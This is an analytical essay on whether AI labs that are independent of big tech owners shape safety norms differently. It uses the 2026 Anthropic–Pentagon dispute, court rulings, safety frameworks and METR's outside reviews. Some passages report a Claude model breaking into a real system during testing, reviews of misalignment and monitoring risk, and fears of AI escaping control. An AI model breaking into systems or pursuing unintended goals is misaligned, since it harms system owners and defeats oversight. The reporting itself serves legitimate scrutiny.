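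Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's contractors and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production, to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential to it.

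Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even outside military work. He made the formal designation on March 3. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models.

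Anthropic's refusal passes the use test more clearly than its decision to withhold Mythos, because Hegseth had told the company what would happen if it refused. Anthropic gave the court evidence that customers might cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Nine months later, Anthropic had kept both limits.

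### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks late on February 27, hours after Trump's order. It accepted "all lawful purposes" wording, but said the deal protected the same two limits as Anthropic's. It also listed three safeguards: the models would run only in the cloud, OpenAI would keep control of the safety software around them, and OpenAI staff with security clearances would stay involved. The safety software makes this arrangement stronger than Anthropic's in one respect, because it can block a request, which a contract term cannot do.

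OpenAI's contractual limits were weaker than Anthropic's two limits, which would have applied whatever the law or Pentagon policy allowed. The wording OpenAI first published barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control, so the limit would loosen if the Pentagon relaxed its policy. The surveillance terms also relied heavily on existing law. After criticism, OpenAI renegotiated within days and added a ban on intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

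### Google's agreement

Google had removed the main obstacle to such a deal 14 months earlier. In February 2025 it deleted its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles, in an announcement that Demis Hassabis co-wrote. Google now promised to weigh benefits against risks, a much weaker constraint because the people doing the weighing may also want the contract. If the pledge had still stood in April 2026, Google would have had to break or repeal it during a public dispute over the same two uses.

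Google's internal review could still stop some military work. On February 11, 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an ethics review, although it officially cited a lack of resources.

In late April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". According to press reports, the two sides agreed that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google accepted that it had no right to veto lawful operational decisions and agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters if the government asked. Nolan reported that the DeepMind researcher Andreas Kirsch called the restrictions "meaningless weasel words".

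| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Refused on February 26 | Announced a deal on February 27 | Signed in April |
| Autonomous weapons | Kept its ban | Banned where law or policy requires human control | "Should not", with no veto |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Kept its ban | Banned if intentional, after a revision | "Should not", with no veto |
| Safety filters | Could monitor only in a limited way | OpenAI controls them | Google adjusts them at the government's request |
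| Who could refuse | Anthropic's managers | OpenAI's managers | Google's managers, not DeepMind's |

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, Lin blocked the government's actions on March 26, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. The government appealed (Metz, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*).

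On August 27 Lin gave judgment for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, punished it without a prior hearing, and misused the procurement law it relied on. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could secretly reach into a deployed model, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin noted that just after the designation the Pentagon was still negotiating with the company and had written, "we are very close here". She did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude, because it may choose its own suppliers.

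A senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist a week later, although *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes some disagreement about the company within the administration.

The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., the only court that reviews decisions under a broader 2018 law on supply-chain security. In April its judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case, weighing a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. On September 25 the court upheld the designation, two to one.

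According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the 2018 law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to do its job. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that no bad motive was necessary, because the definition depends on a company's conduct, not its reasons. Anthropic had denied having any remote switch to turn Claude off. Katsas answered that it shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one forever. He also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

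Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate" meant deceptive sabotage, because the law lists it beside words such as "sabotage", and that Congress had not meant to punish a supplier for openly enforcing its own terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings can stand together because the laws define the risk differently. For now the Pentagon may keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026), but the wider boycott that Hegseth announced in February is unlawful under Lin's judgment. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing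 on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

If the September ruling survives, it will make refusal riskier for owned and partnered labs alike. CCIA, a trade group, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increases uncertainty for contractors generally. Refusal might be riskier still for an owned lab, because the government could designate its parent, which may sell far more to federal agencies than the lab does.

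### What Anthropic's partners did

Hegseth's first announcement was more dangerous to Anthropic than the loss of the Pentagon as a customer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all defence contractors. A ban on doing business with Anthropic would have forced them to give up either their military work or a lab that they supply with computing power and whose models they sell.

The formal letter Anthropic received on March 4 was narrower. Amodei said it restricted customers' use of Claude only as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Within days Amazon, Google and Microsoft said they would keep offering Claude for other work. They did, and Anthropic stayed on the marketplaces that bring in much of its revenue.

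Microsoft also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the California case. Google filed none, though Alex Turner, a researcher on DeepMind's safety team, had sent its lawyers several memos urging one. The Washington docket lists no brief from Amazon, Google or Microsoft in its own name, but four technology trade groups that have all three as members jointly backed Anthropic there (Industry Trade Associations, 2026).

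Amazon and Google also made large new investment agreements with Anthropic in April, while the Pentagon's label was in force. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Amazon recorded a gain of $50.5 billion on its Anthropic preferred stock in the second quarter alone. The Pentagon's main cloud contract is capped at $9 billion, shared among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Amazon and Google had good financial reason to stand by Anthropic.

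No public evidence shows that any of the three pressed Anthropic to drop its limits. But the press reported in March that some of Anthropic's investors had urged it to calm the dispute, and a large partner could have done the same privately. All three also took the business that Anthropic had refused by signing their own classified-use deals. Michael presented those deals as a "counterstatement" to Anthropic's position.

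Anthropic's partners never had to choose between the lab and the Pentagon. If the courts had let Hegseth's full boycott stand, each partner would have had to decide whether to keep supplying Anthropic with chips. A partnered lab's independence therefore depends partly on how much government pressure its partners can withstand, which this dispute did not test.

### Trying to change Google from inside

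Turner's account of trying to stop Google's deal is the most detailed public description of what staff at the owned lab could do. It gives only his side, and he chose not to quote private conversations, so outsiders cannot check much of it.

Turner thought Google would ignore another mass petition but might listen if a few people it could hardly replace threatened to leave. He chose Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, who had signed a 2018 pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons. In late February he gathered about 250 signatures on a letter asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed the two limits. He also helped persuade Dean to sign a brief supporting Anthropic, which Google and OpenAI employees filed in their personal capacities.

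The brief may have had some effect. The New York Times reported in March that the brief had added to Pentagon officials' worries that Google might sign a contract and then withdraw, as it did in 2018 after protests over Project Maven. Meanwhile, several managers told Turner that Google would not accept an "all lawful use" deal.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal because he expected a vague objection to produce a vague contract. The proposal required human control over each use of force and banned AI profiling of people who were not already under investigation. A seven-member review body under the chief scientist would advise on military contracts. Google could overrule the body but would have to disclose any overruling to its AI staff in a yearly report. Turner met Dean on March 17 and proposed that he lead the body, but Dean did not take up the idea.

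On April 1 Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner says they never did. He also says he and more than 600 colleagues signed a letter to Sundar Pichai just before the deal became public. Nolan counted more than 580 signatures and dated the letter after the deal was signed. Turner resigned in June. He knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, a director who worked on Android security.

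Hassabis has defended the opposite strategy. He told Sebastian Mallaby that after he failed to win DeepMind a separate legal structure, he decided to earn trust within Google, so that "when a safety issue comes up, you can help to decide it". Turner replied that the Pentagon contract was about the clearest possible test of this strategy, and that DeepMind's leaders had not obtained a single binding term. Turner's point is strong if they tried to get one. But Hassabis may not have wanted one, since he has said publicly that the world has become more dangerous and that Google needs to work with governments.

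DeepMind staff in London began a union campaign in May, partly over the contract, and it was still at an early stage in August. Nolan reported that the two sides had already clashed over which employees the union would represent, and that some staff worried that managers in California would be less willing to compromise. Google says it is negotiating in good faith.

### Why only Anthropic refused

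Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it was a separate company. Amazon and Google accepted the terms for their own services but could not accept them on Anthropic's behalf. DeepMind's founders had obtained a ban on military use in 2014, but DeepMind could not refuse because Google decided whether to sign the contract for Gemini.

Separation did not make refusal likely, though. OpenAI was also free to refuse but signed a deal within hours, and Reflection, a start-up that builds open models, signed later in the spring. Michael named eight companies that had accepted the terms. The other six were Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and SpaceX. Counting Anthropic, three of the nine companies were separate labs. If one of the nine was bound to refuse and ownership made no difference, there was a one in three chance that it would be a separate lab.

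It is also uncertain whether an independent DeepMind would have refused. Hassabis and DeepMind both signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons, but he later co-wrote the announcement that ended Google's own ban. He may have changed his mind because of world events, or because he worked for a company that wanted the contracts. Google's ownership changed the result only if he did not sincerely agree with the company.

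The founders' values probably explain more of the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic told the court that giving up the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and Amodei had published a long essay in January on the dangers of AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. But a person's values can settle such a decision only if that person has the authority to make it. Google signed even though Dean had publicly pledged to oppose such weapons and had backed Anthropic in court. Amodei held similar views and ran the company that had to decide.

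Money is a weaker explanation. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of roughly $14 billion in February. Particle News reported that this revenue had reached $47 billion by early June. Rapid growth made the refusal easier to afford, but one defence contract was small for Google too, so its size cannot explain why Google accepted. Google had more to fear from an angry administration, because it sells to many federal agencies and was defending itself against government antitrust cases. Turner cited both reasons in a memo predicting that Google would sign. An owned lab is exposed to all its parent's disputes with the government, including those unrelated to AI.

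The labs also negotiated at different times, which makes them harder to compare. Anthropic was defending limits that the Pentagon had already accepted in an existing contract, which is easier than winning new ones. OpenAI may have obtained better terms than Google because it negotiated when the Pentagon had just lost its main supplier and urgently needed another. By April the Pentagon had other suppliers, and Google had had two months to see what happened to Anthropic after it refused.

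## Whether influence on industry norms depends on independence

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, but eight other companies accepted them, so its refusal did not set an industry norm. A safety-focused lab may still do more good by changing how other developers behave than through its own models, because a disaster could start at any developer. Anthropic hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be careful. If only an independent company can start such a race, that is another argument for partnership over acquisition.

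### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework from a frontier lab in September 2023. The framework sorted models by level of danger, loosely following the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens, and committed Anthropic to pause training if it could not put a level's safeguards in place in time. OpenAI published its own framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs that month.

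People at several organisations were already working on the idea, so these dates don't prove that the others copied Anthropic. In May 2023 a group led by DeepMind researchers, with co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed testing models for extreme risks and using the results to decide on training and release. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, was also promoting such policies. Before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies.

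If the labs had simply copied Anthropic, their frameworks would probably resemble each other more. OpenAI rated models from low to critical in four areas, including persuasion, which Anthropic's levels did not cover. Google DeepMind set separate thresholds for each kind of risk. All three tie tests to safeguards, but a shared origin would explain that as well as copying would. Anthropic's example may have led OpenAI to publish its framework some months earlier. It explains little about Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which published when the Seoul deadline arrived.

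Laws now set much of this norm. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any important change within 30 days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for something similar. Both treat owned and independent labs alike. Legislators probably found these rules easier to pass because companies already had frameworks, but a framework from an owned lab would have helped just as much. DeepMind needed Google's agreement to publish its framework, and Google had little reason to refuse because it did not plan to implement the framework until early 2025.

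Labs have also followed one another in loosening their rules. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Anthropic weakened its own framework ten months later. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a similar change on military work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses and later sought defence partnerships. The two limits Anthropic defended against the Pentagon are much narrower than its original ban.

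### Lobbying against a partner

A separate lab can publicly oppose its partners over legislation. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic said that July that it would support the bill if legislators amended it, mainly to punish actual disasters instead of policing precautions beforehand. After legislators made several of the changes, Dario Amodei told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) therefore oversimplifies when it counts Anthropic among the opponents. The governor vetoed the bill, and Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, the weaker law now in force.

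DeepMind could not take a different public position from Google on SB 1047. The most its employees could do was sign a letter supporting the bill as individuals, along with staff from other labs.

Anthropic's disagreement with its partners was sharper in June 2025, when the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei argued against the proposal in the New York Times, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Many governors and children's advocates had also fought it, so Anthropic's contribution was probably small. But Amazon and Google were major investors in Anthropic while it publicly opposed their lobbyists, and there is no public sign that either retaliated.

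OpenAI was equally free to disagree with Microsoft, but it still opposed SB 1047. A separate lab also has commercial interests in how the government regulates AI. In October 2025, 404 Media quoted David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, responded partly by stressing how much he agreed with the administration, including on using AI in medicine to help people. SB 53 is weak evidence that Anthropic was using fear to get rules that suit it, because the law's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including Anthropic.

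Safety advocates made almost the opposite complaint in October 2026, after the press obtained a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted for a few congressional offices. They thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, using an independent evaluator's assessment, and federal law would override some state rules. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, wrote that Anthropic was used to being seen as the safety-minded lab and was now on the defensive.

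Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, but that the bar for using it should not be so high that nobody ever does. He promised clearer language on the states' role. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that the government must be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone. He also noted that the lab would probably choose the evaluator the government relied on. To him, the draft looked like the work of a company putting its business interests first.

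The draft shows that a lab needs little pressure from partners to soften its own proposals. Anthropic would sell fewer models if officials could halt them quickly, whatever Amazon or Google thought. On November 30, Amodei published an essay calling for significant federal regulation. Anthropic's shares rose sharply the same day, according to Nitzberg's *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* (2026), so the call did not obviously frighten investors.

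### Letting outsiders check

Outside evaluators can make a lab's safety claims more believable, and one lab's openness may embarrass others into allowing outside evaluation too. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025), which Anthropic published in October 2025 alongside an independent review by METR, rated the risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own as very low. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a less favourable review of a later report on the danger that AI might take over AI research. METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was low, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

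The reviews of autumn 2026 went further. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined whether Anthropic's models might cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals nobody intended. The reviewers had only the company's internal report to work from. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples in the internal report that were missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic monitored its models less well than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

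For November's study, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's resulting *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic could no longer stop METR from stating its main conclusions about risk, but it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

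METR also criticised what Anthropic had told the public. In August the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just under two and added that the speedup might plausibly be higher. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from July's models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in its amended share-sale filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

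METR's criticism may have prompted that announcement, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. Publishing the findings two weeks before the public offering took some courage. It may have done less damage than it seems, because a report that a company is improving its products twice as fast as before is not bad news for people about to buy its shares. The suggestion that Anthropic had understated the figure was more damaging.

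Outside review also improved Anthropic's own work. While gathering records for METR in August, the company found test transcripts that its earlier search had missed, which contained a fourth case of a Claude model breaking into a real system. Anthropic then widened the search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no other cases as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

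A lab inside a larger company can also allow such reviews. Google took part with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR lists Google DeepMind and Amazon among its past partners. No public study of Google as deep as November's is known. Google would have to approve one, and it would have the same reason as Anthropic to hide research methods from rivals. It would probably have more to hide, because its decision would also cover data about its chips and other products.

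### Research and staff

Safety research has spread between labs largely regardless of who owned them. In 2017 researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, which Google already owned, jointly showed that people could train an AI system by comparing pairs of its behaviours and choosing the better one. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic later used versions of that method to train ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. DeepMind has also released tools that let outsiders study the inner workings of Google's smaller open models.

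Google's size has helped DeepMind with research that is useful only if widely adopted. DeepMind developed SynthID, a hidden watermark for AI-generated content, and Google said it had marked more than 10 billion images, videos and other items by May 2025. A separate lab could have invented the watermark, but it would have had to persuade other companies to use it. However, Google's limits on what DeepMind may publish reduce its influence on industry norms.

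DeepMind's strongest influence is on Google. Its safety framework governs Gemini, and its researchers test the models Google uses in its products. Anthropic can influence Google only if Google chooses to copy its practices.

Separate labs matter more for staff. Jan Leike, for example, moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and later to Anthropic. A researcher who can move to a lab with similar resources can threaten to leave more convincingly, so managers may listen more carefully. A lab owned by a larger company could also hire such people, but if large technology companies had bought every frontier lab, a dissenter could only choose between parent companies.

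### Whether a careful lab speeds up the race

The case against separate safety-focused labs starts with their origins, since people worried about a leading lab founded them and added a competitor each time. Elon Musk and Sam Altman founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they did not want Google, DeepMind's owner, to control advanced AI. The Amodeis and their colleagues founded Anthropic because they distrusted OpenAI.

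Anthropic defends this as a "calculated bet". In a passage Lansing quotes, it reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused labs should be at the frontier. The bet requires Anthropic to keep up with the frontier. It gets the attention of legislators and rivals because it has some of the best models and many customers, and it needs those customers to pay for the next model.

That success affects other labs. Google gathered its AI leadership in California in August 2026 to try to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, so the rise of two separate labs contributed to DeepMind's loss of autonomy. METR's benchmark analysis estimated that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times its earlier rate, compared with 1.4 times when METR included every developer's models. The safety-focused lab may therefore be speeding up more than the field, although METR thought that Anthropic's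 earlier results might have understated its progress.

In February 2026 competition led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause training on its own if its safeguards fell behind. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also pointed to weak government regulation and the difficulty of measuring dangerous abilities precisely. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic announced the change on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, but there is no public evidence that the Pentagon, Amazon or Google asked for it.

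Anthropic's new policy loosens its earlier commitments but requires regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases. METR criticised these reports in the autumn. Critics thought the reports did not make up for the looser commitments. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" and that the company had always worried too much about distant catastrophes and too little about present harms. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development and faster development gives labs reason to loosen them again.

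The disagreement is about how other labs would respond to a pause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pause by all labs would do the public 100 units of good, while a pause by Anthropic alone would do 20 units of harm because less careful labs would set the pace. Pausing first is then worth the risk if the chance that the others follow is above one in six. Anthropic evidently thinks the chance is low. People who believe that Anthropic drives the race would say that pausing alone does the public no harm, so Anthropic should pause no matter how unlikely the others are to follow. Nobody has good estimates of the real numbers.

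*The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, appeared on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself, despite its own warnings that such AI could escape human control, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) calls the company's attempt to build such AI reckless. The organisers also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026).

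The signatories include Max Tegmark, whose institute campaigned for a pause in 2023, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI faster. They can't all object to Anthropic for the same reason, and a few run AI companies. Another signatory is Oliver Hart, whose work with Grossman is a main reason to think a separate lab can protect its decisions better than an owned one, so he evidently does not think being separate makes a lab safe.

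In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had set out to prove that a cautious lab can succeed in business, and to get its rivals competing on safety too. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Their opinion is a forecast, and it probably reflects how capable Anthropic's models are as much as how carefully the company behaves.

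The pause pledge failed as a norm, as critics say. No other leading lab adopted an unconditional version, and Anthropic dropped its own before it ever had to pause. The critics are less convincing when they argue that the race would be much slower without Anthropic, since Google, OpenAI, Meta and several Chinese companies would still be in it. Amodei called on the industry to slow down in September 2026, and two months later METR's findings supported his call with better evidence than any outsider could have produced. Anthropic could supply that evidence only because it was doing the research that worried people.

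### What an owned lab could do

| Channel | Does it need a separate company? | Does it need a frontier model? | Would a parent's scale help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | No, if the parent agrees to publish | Mostly, or rivals have little reason to notice | Yes, the parent can apply one to many products |
| Lobbying | Yes, when lab and parent disagree | It helps the lab get a hearing | Only for positions that the parent shares |
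| Outside evaluators | No, but the parent decides on access | Yes, for the most important risks | Little, and the parent has more secrets to protect |
| Research | No | For some of it | Yes, through chips and products |
| Staff | Yes, to give dissenters somewhere to go | Yes, to attract the best researchers | It pays for salaries and chips |

An owned lab only has to persuade its parent to change how a very large company behaves, while a separate lab has to persuade rivals who may gain by ignoring it. If DeepMind convinced Google to adopt a strict release rule, the rule would immediately apply to Gemini everywhere. But Google can also reverse a norm across the whole company at once, as it did when it withdrew its pledge not to use AI for weapons.
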